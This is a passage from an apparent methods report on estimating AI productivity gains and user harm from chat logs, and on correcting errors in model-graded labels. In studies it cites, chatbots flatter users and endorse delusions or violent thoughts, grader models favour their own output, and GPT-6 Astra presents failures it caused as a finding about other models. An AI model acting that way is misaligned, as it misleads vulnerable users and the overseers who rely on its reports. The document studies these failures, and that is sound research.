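Tasks that account for only about 11% of US wages could produce this result if each became five times as fast. Halving those speedups to 2.5 would lower the estimate from 1.8 to about 1.0, because ln 2.5 is 57% of ln 5. Twofold errors in the speedups are plausible, given how much estimates of task length vary between models.

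### Failures, bottlenecks and rare tasks

In January 2026, Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation with a larger sample and two adjustments. They multiplied each task's gain, ln F, by Claude's judged success rate for the task. They also allowed slow tasks to hold back fast ones within each occupation. For this, they used a formula that combines the factors as

G = (Σₜ hₜ Fₜ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

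The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The original calculation assumes σ is 1. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so the ones AI doesn't speed up become bottlenecks. If σ is above 1, workers can gain more by concentrating on the tasks AI speeds up most.

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes the old-workload calculation from the previous section. If half of a job's old work becomes four times as fast, the gain is 1.6 when σ is 0.5 and 2 when σ is 1.

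| Calculation | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Weighted by success | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Elasticity of 0.5, weighted by success | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The figures are percentage points of extra productivity growth per year. Success matters less when tasks are complements, because the slow tasks already limit the gain. The API results are more sensitive to the elasticity because API use is concentrated in fewer tasks and occupations.

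Multiplying by the success rate may be too generous. If every failed task has to be redone by hand, the average factor on Claude.ai falls from about 12 to 2.4. If ln F fell by the same proportion for every task, the 1.8 points would drop to about 0.6, even without bottlenecks. Appel and colleagues defend their adjustment by suggesting that a task may consist of smaller parts and workers may use AI only on those where it helps. That is reasonable for people who know in advance where AI will fail, but others will lose time on failed attempts.

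The choice of tasks matters more than any of these adjustments. Lowering the cutoff from 200 appearances in a million conversations to 15 raises the estimate from 1.8 points a year to about 5, enough to make workers over 60% more productive after a decade.

The estimate is so sensitive because the formula ignores how often people use AI for a task once it passes the cutoff. It applies the task's full time savings factor to all the hours US workers spend on it, whether the task has 15 conversations or 60,000. Fifteen conversations may show that AI can sometimes help, but they are weak evidence that it would help everyone who does the task. Excluding the task, however, assumes that AI would never help anyone with it. Because Appel and colleagues set their cutoff to match the earlier 1.8, the agreement between the two studies does not independently confirm that figure.

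### An exercise, not a forecast

The calculation rests on several strong assumptions. One is that everyone in the United States adopts AI for the included tasks within ten years. Others are that Claude's time estimates are accurate on average and that the examples people brought to Claude are typical of each task across the economy. The calculation also assumes that businesses invest in more equipment and buildings as productivity rises, and that neither the models nor people's skill in using them improves.

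Anthropic describes the result as an exercise based on current usage, "not a prediction" of what is most likely to happen. It also suggests that 1.8 points could be an approximate lower bound as models improve, although uneven adoption might reduce the gains in the short term. Better models are a good reason to expect larger gains than those from the AI of 2025, but the figure is not a lower bound, because overestimated task times, failed tasks and bottlenecks could each reduce it.

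Universal adoption was still far off in 2026. Bick and colleagues found that workers used AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half did. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, concluded that AI's effect on national productivity growth appeared small so far. They attributed the recent rise in growth mainly to factors that predated the spread of generative AI. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's calculation, which assumes everyone has adopted AI, but they show how much AI's effect on productivity depends on whether and when that happens.

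Anthropic has since built a model that lets people vary some of these assumptions. In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, users enter how capable they expect AI to be and how widely they expect businesses to use it, and the model calculates what the US economy would look like in 2030. The scenarios range from business as usual to growth faster than any in economic history.

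## Estimating harm from logs

A log study of harm may count concerning content, risky patterns between user and assistant, or actual harm to someone. For example, a user's message that colleagues are following them is concerning content. The pattern is risky if the assistant confirms the suspicion every time the user raises it, and actual harm occurs if the user then confronts a colleague and loses their job.

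A transcript can show concerning content and patterns, but it shows the resulting harm only if the user comes back and mentions it. Concerning content often leads to no harm, since a novelist could write the same lines for a character. Harm can also occur without any warning in the transcript. If a sign error in an analyst's financial model leads a client to take a bad loan, the conversation about the model can still look routine.

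### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. The paper measured potential rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript seldom reveals a person's values.

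Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales. Reality distortion potential is severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion. Value judgment distortion potential is severe if the user systematically hands moral judgments to the assistant, and action distortion potential is severe if the user hands over decisions in many parts of life.

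Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Claude found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. If Claude's rate applied to an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential.

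Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. Some users wrote that they had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Others described acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Using Claude to analyze the conversations, the researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of them and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgments.

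The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people may not tell the assistant about their regrets. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had nothing to report. But the figures are lower bounds only if Claude raised few false alarms. The researchers tuned these questions on a handful of real examples and argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have made many obvious mistakes. This is a fair argument against a high error rate but a weaker one against a low rate, because wrongly flagging 1 conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce the whole 0.048%.

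In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those flagged for moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three scales. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, and those signs often included expressions of regret.

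This is a serious problem for anyone who uses satisfaction as evidence that a conversation did no harm. But the finding doesn't show that users prefer a distorting answer to a sound one, because each person rated a whole conversation without seeing the alternative. The study also tested whether a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training would favor disempowering ones. On 360 prompts written to provoke such answers, the model did not strongly favor or discourage them.

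### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of a mental health crisis when they use ChatGPT. Its October 2025 figures are mostly counts of concerning content.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
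| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures are not directly comparable because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. The shares therefore correspond to at least 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. These counts don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have been in crisis anyway, some may have found help through it, and the logs don't record how they would have fared without it.

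OpenAI also measured how the assistant responded, which comes closer to measuring a risky pattern. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms or suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians who judged responses to difficult test conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so no automated grader could agree with all of them.

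In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new rates. If the previous October's rate for suicidal planning or intent had held, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of it. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also released its first report on teenagers' use by October 2026.

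### When most flags are wrong

Rare events are difficult to count even with an accurate classifier. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
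| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The classifier would flag about 1.1% of conversations as harmful, 11 times the true rate. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags (about 8%) would be correct. Catching every harmful conversation would hardly help, because nearly all the error comes from wrongly flagging harmless ones. For half its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of harmless conversations.

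OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task with testing for a rare disease, and says it tolerates some false positives to detect enough of the real cases. Its announcement gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell how many of the flagged users were in trouble.

False alarms add up when harm is counted by user. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 conversation in 10,000, each user has 15 conversations a week, and the errors are independent, about 0.15% of users will have at least one false flag in a given week. That is as large as OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning or intent. An error rate that would be excellent for most purposes could therefore distort the result, though nothing suggests that OpenAI's classifiers work this badly.

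A second classifier can remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, it would keep 81 harmful conversations and about 10 harmless ones from the 1,089 flagged, so nearly 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two models from the same company may well misread the same joke or piece of fiction, which would make the second check less useful.

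The disempowerment study also worked in two steps, but its severe ratings could still contain many errors. The 0.076% rate corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly given a severe rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations that reached it, those errors alone would number about 1,100. Sharma and colleagues tested Opus on only 50 conversations that a person had rated on seven scales. It matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

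That is decent agreement for such ratings, but it provides little information about rare errors. Even if Opus had made no mistakes on a given scale, 50 conversations could not rule out an error rate of several percent. "Within one level" is also a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a grader who always answered "moderate" would meet it for every rating except "none". Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise.

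The general formula for correcting a reported rate requires the classifier's error rates, which are not known for rare harms.

### How labels overstate problems

The arithmetic above assumes that the classifier makes mistakes at random. Anthropic Insights is also biased toward finding problems, and Anthropic documents the source of this bias.

A question that demands a judgment about every conversation can lead Claude to find fault even when it behaved well. Anthropic gives the example of asking about each user's attitude towards running. Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. That mistake is obvious, but "the assistant failed to consider the user's feelings" would look plausible in a table of results even if it were just as unfounded.

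The next distortion comes when Claude names the clusters, under instructions to prefer names that clearly describe harmful behavior and not to hesitate to identify harmful topics. These instructions favor recall (catching as many real cases as possible) over precision (being right about the cases flagged), which suits safety staff, who would rather read a few false alarms than miss a real case. Claude also tends to err towards naming a problem when asked about harm.

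As a result, ordinary legal guidance can be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats can be labeled "overconfidence". A cluster's name often describes its most worrying members. For example, a cluster of 500 conversations might include 20 in which the assistant flattered a user's delusion and 480 in which it politely agreed with the user. A reader who sees "uncritical sycophancy" beside the number 500 will overestimate how many of the conversations were harmful.

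The accuracy figures for Anthropic Insights cover only topics, so they can't be used to estimate the size of these errors. For harm, Anthropic recommends flagging conversations with a separate classifier before clustering them.

The disempowerment study followed this advice. Claude rated the conversations before clustering them, and "none" was always an available answer, so the main rates don't come from a forced choice. The descriptions deserve more caution, because Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. Their classifier for users who treat the assistant as an authority also flagged users who put themselves in authority over the assistant, including some who made it call them "Master".

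Even a careful grader has trouble judging harm when the facts lie outside the conversation. In one of the study's examples of severe reality distortion potential, a user believes their husband is poisoning them, and the assistant agrees that this is alarming and urges the user to leave at once. The log shows that the assistant checked nothing, but it doesn't show whether the husband is dangerous, and if he is, the flagged advice may have been right.

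### ChatGPT and loneliness, measured twice

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT with a log study and a randomized trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full.

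The log study covered more than 3 million conversations and focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, meaning anyone who had ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day. They ran 25 classifiers on the transcripts to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name.

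Most of the heavy users seldom or never triggered most of the classifiers. The cues came largely from the top tenth, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. Logs are well suited to finding such people, because a survey of a thousand users might include hardly any. Among about 400 people who answered a survey and had enough conversations in English, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered more of the classifiers. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect a real difference between users.

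The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users for up to three months. Most changed little, while small groups showed more or fewer cues over time. The logs did not show why. Phang and colleagues point out that the model's behavior or something in the person's life, such as a breakup, might have caused a change. The logs also did not show whether anyone had become lonelier.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

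The differences between the groups were small. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. On a loneliness scale of 1 to 4, the coefficients were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent.

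Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot weakens the comparison somewhat. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people assigned text used it for 4.4. The assigned group therefore partly affected time spent, so a comparison that holds time constant is no longer fully randomized.

Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures. This is a correlation, although it sounds more like evidence of harm than the other findings do. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum, and those who socialized less at the start tended to use it more. A bad month could also make someone both lonelier and keener to talk to a chatbot.

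The trial also could not show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, since every participant used one. On average, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that the season or the holidays could explain this. Four weeks may also be too short for harm to develop, and people paid to discuss a set topic may not behave like those who open ChatGPT because they want company.

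The trial corrected an impression that the logs alone would have given, that talking aloud makes people more emotional. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text. But when the trial randomly assigned voice or text, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional cues, and the assistant's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional contact choose voice.

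That is probably a large part of the explanation, though the trial may understate the effect of voice on people who like it, since nearly 70% of participants had never used it before. Participants who were lonelier at the start of the trial also tended to produce more emotional cues. An emotional transcript therefore partly reflects the person's earlier state, which matters for any study that treats such transcripts as signs of harm.

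### Starting from people who were harmed

Researchers can also start with people who report harm and then study their logs. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. Many came through a support group. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

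The histories contained 391,562 messages. A language model labeled them using 28 categories and agreed with the researchers (kappa 0.57) nearly as well as the researchers agreed with one another (kappa 0.61). It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. In about a third of cases where users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them.

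Unlike in the large studies, the harm here is known from outside the log. But 19 volunteers cannot show how common such harm is. The study also cannot show that sycophancy caused the harm, because it has no comparison group and chatbots might flatter unharmed people just as often. Moore and colleagues also excluded histories without signs of delusion, which partly explains the high rate of delusional messages.

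Histories like these could still help test the large studies. If a classifier built to find dangerous conversations missed most of the ones in which people are known to have been harmed, the low rates it reports would not show that such conversations are rare. Running it on the histories of similar people who came to no harm would show how many false alarms it raises.

### Uses and blind spots

Counts of concerning conversations can be valuable even when most of the flags are wrong, because they can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. In one cluster from the disempowerment study, users asked Claude to write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before sending each one. A company can examine how its model behaves in such conversations without knowing whether they make up 0.01% or 0.03% of the total.

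Counts can also reveal a trend if the classifier and the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags both stay the same. In the base-rate example, if the number of harmful conversations doubled from 100 to 200 in 100,000, the reported rate would rise from 1.09% to 1.18%. The increase of 0.09 percentage points is close to the true increase of 0.1, but the reported rate would grow by only 8% even though harm had doubled. If the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged rose from 1% to 1.1%, perhaps because a new model wrote more warmly, the reported rate would rise by about the same amount with no change in harm.

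Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to a year of rated conversations and found that disempowerment potential had increased, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects doesn't fully explain the trend. A change in who leaves ratings might explain it. If Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will rate a conversation to complain about one, and emotional conversations will make up a larger share of those rated. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because it expects to keep refining its definitions.

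The same methods can miss harm altogether. The disempowerment study excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so it doesn't count people whom a user set out to hurt with Claude's help. In a test on rated conversations, its first screening step also removed about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. And the study assessed each conversation separately. The histories that Moore and colleagues collected often ran to thousands of messages over many conversations, and a belief that grows gradually over that many might not look severe in any one of them.

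## Errors in model-graded labels and how far they can be corrected

Success rates and counts of harm both depend on labels that a model assigns to transcripts, and some of those labels are wrong. Whether the errors follow a pattern matters more than how many there are. A grader that misjudges one conversation in five can still rank two products correctly if it makes the same kinds of errors at the same rates on both. If its errors favor one product, even a grader that misjudges only one in twenty can create a small difference where none exists.

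### Random mistakes and uneven ones

When a model labels each conversation a success or a failure, its sensitivity is the share of real successes it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of real failures it labels correctly. If both are the same for every kind of user and task, the errors shrink the measured differences between groups but don't change their ranking. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, a true gap of 20 points between two groups appears as 20 × (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 10 points.

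If a model misjudges one kind of task more often than another, its labels can show a difference in success rates where none exists. In the January 2026 Economic Index, Claude labeled 78% of requests about personal life management successful, against 61% of software requests. Suppose the true rate was 60% for both, and Claude correctly labeled 90% of the successes in each. If it also correctly labeled 80% of the failed software requests, where error messages are visible, but only 40% of the failed personal ones, the measured success rates would be 62% for software and 78% for personal life management. These error rates are invented and probably differ more between tasks than the real ones, but they reproduce almost all of the published difference.

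### New wording and new graders

Labels can also change with the wording of the question. Claude's time estimates held up well when Anthropic rephrased the question, but other labels may not. *Just Ask the Model*, a paper on AI evaluation of research, cites 2026 work in which subtle changes to the framing of a task systematically shifted models' answers. It compares this to specification search, in which a researcher tries many versions of an analysis and keeps the one with the most appealing result. Researchers who reword a question about logs until the answers look plausible may likewise be fitting the labels to what they expected to find.

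Replacing the grading model has a similar effect, which matters most for trends. Anthropic switched its grading model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between the August and November 2025 samples of the Economic Index. Over the same period, the share of Claude.ai conversations labeled "directive", meaning the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, fell from 39% to 32%. Appel and colleagues suggest that new product features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively.

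The new grader could also explain the drop. If Sonnet 4.5 put 18% of the conversations that Sonnet 4 would have called directive into other categories, the directive share would fall by seven points with no change in behavior. Grading one sample with both models would separate the two explanations. Keeping the old grader permanently would not solve the problem, because an older model may misread the longer and harder work that people bring to newer ones.

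### Models that grade their own work

In most of Anthropic's log studies, Claude grades conversations with Claude. A model might rate its own work highly because the work is good, so a test for leniency needs an outside measure of quality. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI provided one by grading six models by hand on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None met the standard for employees, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work.

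Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of unsigned notes, reports that the scores of a grader built on OpenAI's GPT-5 matched human experts' less closely when it assessed capable OpenAI models. This is weak evidence that the grader was lenient toward those models, because agreement was highest for less capable models in general, whose work is easier to tell apart from a person's.

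A model can also overrate its work because it doesn't understand what went wrong. In a pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra gave other models a token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Another copy of GPT-6 Astra reading the transcript could easily make the same mistake and record the experiment as a success.

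This evidence doesn't show how many points of Claude's 67% judged success rate on Claude.ai come from leniency. A log grader usually judges one conversation by itself, so a preference between two pieces of work doesn't translate directly into a success rate. The effect on comparisons between models is also hard to predict. If a new Claude model grades both its own conversations and its predecessor's, self-preference could make the improvement look larger than it was.

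Using another company's model as the grader would avoid self-preference, but not the errors that models share. METR used GPT-5 to grade work done with Claude Code, and GPT-5 still tended to assume success when a user left without comment. A company may also be unable to send its users' private conversations to a competitor.

### When one grader supplies both labels

Errors shared by two labels are more dangerous than noise when a study looks for a relationship between those labels. Suppose that half of users are experts, half of sessions succeed, and expertise has no effect on success. A grader labels 80% of sessions correctly. The other 20% read smoothly, and the grader labels them all "expert" and "successful", regardless of the truth.

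In 1,000 sessions, the grader would label 600 users as experts and 400 of their sessions as successes. It would label the other 400 users as novices and 200 of their sessions as successes. The apparent success rates would be 67% for experts and 50% for novices, a 17-point gap caused entirely by the grading. If the errors were independent, the two rates would be equal, apart from chance. The gap would remain in a larger sample, where the narrower margin of error would make it look more convincing.

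In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, one model, Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rated both the user's expertise and the session's success. The two ratings rose together, but the grading itself may explain part of this correlation, because seeing that a session ended well could make the user's early instructions look more precise than they were. Psychologists call this influence of one judgment on another a halo effect, and *Just Ask the Model* cites evidence of it in model scoring.

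Claude rates a user who tends to correct it as more expert, but it also counts pushback as a sign of failure. If an accountant tells Claude that a rule applies only to last year's invoices, the message could therefore raise both the expertise rating and the failure score. In the full sample, this would probably weaken the link between expertise and success.

A model might label a session as troubled because of an expert's routine corrections, even if it was going fairly well, and then count its success as a recovery. Anthropic found that 15% of experts' troubled sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices', and some of that difference could come from such mislabeling. But the experts' troubled sessions also had about twice the estimated value of the novices', which suggests that experts were stuck on harder problems and that the comparison may understate their advantage.

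Anthropic ran several checks, and each answers a different objection:

| Check | What Anthropic did | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Compared labels with automatic records, such as lines of code changed. More than 90% of sessions labeled as creating or modifying code did change code. | Whether the ratings of expertise and success are right |
| Reference model | Compared labels with those of a strong reference model, which agreed on the majority of sessions | Errors that both models make |
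| Controls | Compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupational group | Errors shared by the expertise and success ratings |

The telemetry check is good evidence that the classifier can recognize what kind of work a session involved. The controls help with the concern that experts choose easier tasks, although most of the controls are themselves model-generated labels. Neither the telemetry check nor the controls address a halo effect.

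Better evidence comes from a result that does not use the success labels. Claude took about 12 actions and wrote 3,200 words per prompt from an expert, compared with about 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. After Anthropic's adjustments, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the whole scale, the increase is about 41% for actions and 63% for output, which is much less than the raw gap but still substantial.

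Claude could have labeled a user an expert because the session was productive, so even this comparison isn't fully independent. The comparison also measures how much the agent did, not whether it succeeded. Expertise probably helps people succeed with Claude Code, but these checks don't show how much.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If researchers know a grader's error rates, they can correct the success rate calculated from its labels. The method comes from epidemiology, where test errors can make a disease look more or less common than it is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders.

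Let θ be the true success rate, p the rate the grader reports, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The reported successes include real successes that the grader recognized and real failures that it wrongly passed:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀), so

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If Claude's sensitivity were 0.9 and its specificity 0.6, the 67% success rate on Claude.ai would imply a true rate of (0.67 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.5, or 54%. Out of 100 conversations with 54 successes, Claude would correctly label 48.6 of the successes and mislabel 18.4 of the 46 failures as successes, for a total of 67.

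The answer depends heavily on the assumed specificity. These figures keep sensitivity at 0.9:

| Assumed specificity | True success rate implied by an observed 67% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 54% |
| 0.7 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 71% |

An imperfect grader can overstate or understate the success rate. Lee and colleagues show that the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when it is above, where q₀ is the share of failures the grader labels correctly and q₁ is the share of successes it labels correctly. With q₀ = 0.6 and q₁ = 0.9, the threshold is 80%.

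For rare events, the correction is even more sensitive to errors in the assumed specificity. In the earlier example of harm, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 flagged 1.089% of conversations, and the formula recovers the true rate of 0.1%. If researchers believed the specificity was 0.991, they would estimate a rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If they believed it was 0.989, the estimate would be slightly below zero.

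To learn a model's error rates, researchers need a calibration set of conversations that have both model labels and trusted labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with trusted labels, the model correctly labeled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers then corrected the model's results for 65,704 pairs.

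The specificity estimate is therefore based on three errors. To account for this, the researchers repeatedly resampled the papers and the error rates and recalculated the result, which widens the margin of error. They also acknowledge assuming that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs, which resampling can't test.

### When a correction makes things worse

The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes successes and failures at the same rate. Because the correction divides by J, a poor grader magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates.

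In the earlier example, personal and software requests had the same true success rate of 60% but reported rates of 78% and 62%. A researcher who assumed a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 for both would correct these to 76% and 44%, doubling the false gap from 16 points to 32.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data. Two AI judges graded two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. For biology, one judge's J was 0.09 on answers by Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 on those by Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected result put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

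The other judge, Gemma 4, also had a lower J on Gemma 3's answers, 0.18 against 0.53. Something about Gemma 3's biology answers apparently made them harder to grade, whether or not the judge was a related model. The first judge, Mistral Large, comes from a different company and showed a similar gap.

Fiedler also simulated comparisons between two models with a true difference of five points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting both with shared error rates gave a more biased estimate than leaving the labels uncorrected. He recommends that researchers estimate J separately for each model and treat the results with caution when J is low or differs between them. The same advice applies to comparing occupations, countries or types of task in a log study, which makes the method more expensive because each group needs its own trusted labels.

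### Combining many model labels with a few trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the trusted labels. Researchers take a random sample of conversations, obtain trusted labels for them, and use the model's labels on all the other conversations to improve the estimate. A refined version, PPI++, estimates a rate as

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂ₛ)

Here Ȳ is the success rate according to the trusted labels, p̂ₛ is the model's rate on the same sample, and p̂ is the model's rate on the full collection. The weight λ controls how much the model's labels count. The estimate uses only the trusted labels when λ is 0 and becomes the original prediction-powered inference estimate when λ is 1.

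Suppose trusted raters find that 54% of 400 randomly chosen conversations succeeded. Claude labels 65% of those 400 as successes, but 67% of the full million, so the sample seems to have a slightly lower success rate than the full set. With λ at 1, the estimate rises by the two-point difference, from 54% to 56%. Claude's leniency cancels out because it raises both of its rates.

The benefit depends on the quality of the grader. With 400 random trusted labels, a true success rate of 54%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, the margins of error would be roughly as follows:

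| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Trusted labels alone | ±4.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.6 |
| PPI++, λ = 0.56 (the best value here) | ±4.1 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than using the trusted labels alone. Even with PPI++, a million labels from Claude improve the estimate only as much as about 150 more trusted labels would. If Claude's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the same 400 trusted labels would give an estimate as precise as about 2,100 trusted labels alone. Prediction-powered inference therefore saves the most trusted labeling when the grader is accurate.

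The advantage over Rogan–Gladen extends beyond this example. According to Fiedler's summary, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds PPI++ more efficient for yes-or-no labels. Lee and colleagues accept that their method can be less precise but prefer it when the calibration set comes from a different mix of conversations.

Design-based supervised learning uses a similar idea and suits studies of relationships, such as the one between expertise and success. For each conversation, researchers calculate an adjusted label:

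Ỹ = Ŷ + (R/π)(Y − Ŷ)

Ŷ is the model's label and Y is the trusted one. R is 1 if the conversation is in the trusted sample and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the researchers would choose it for that sample. Most conversations keep the model's label. But if a conversation had a 1% chance of selection, and the model called it a success (1) while the trusted raters called it a failure (0), its adjusted label is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99.

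That number represents about 100 similar conversations whose errors nobody checked, so it makes no sense for a single conversation. Averages of the adjusted labels are right even if the model is a poor grader. Researchers can then use the adjusted labels in a regression in place of the model's own.

The method also lets researchers sample some conversations more often than others, as long as they know each conversation's chance of being chosen and none is zero. For a study of harm, they might check every flagged conversation and one in 1,000 of the rest. For the Claude Code study, they would need trusted ratings of both expertise and success, ideally from different people, so that one person's impression of a session could not influence both ratings.

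### Finding a trusted sample

Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning both assume that the trusted sample comes from the same population as the conversations under study, an assumption that log studies often cannot meet.

Anthropic Insights prevents researchers from reading the conversations, so they cannot draw 400 at random and label them. Appel and colleagues checked their questions on feedback conversations, which are not a random sample, since people may be more likely to submit a conversation when something has gone wrong.

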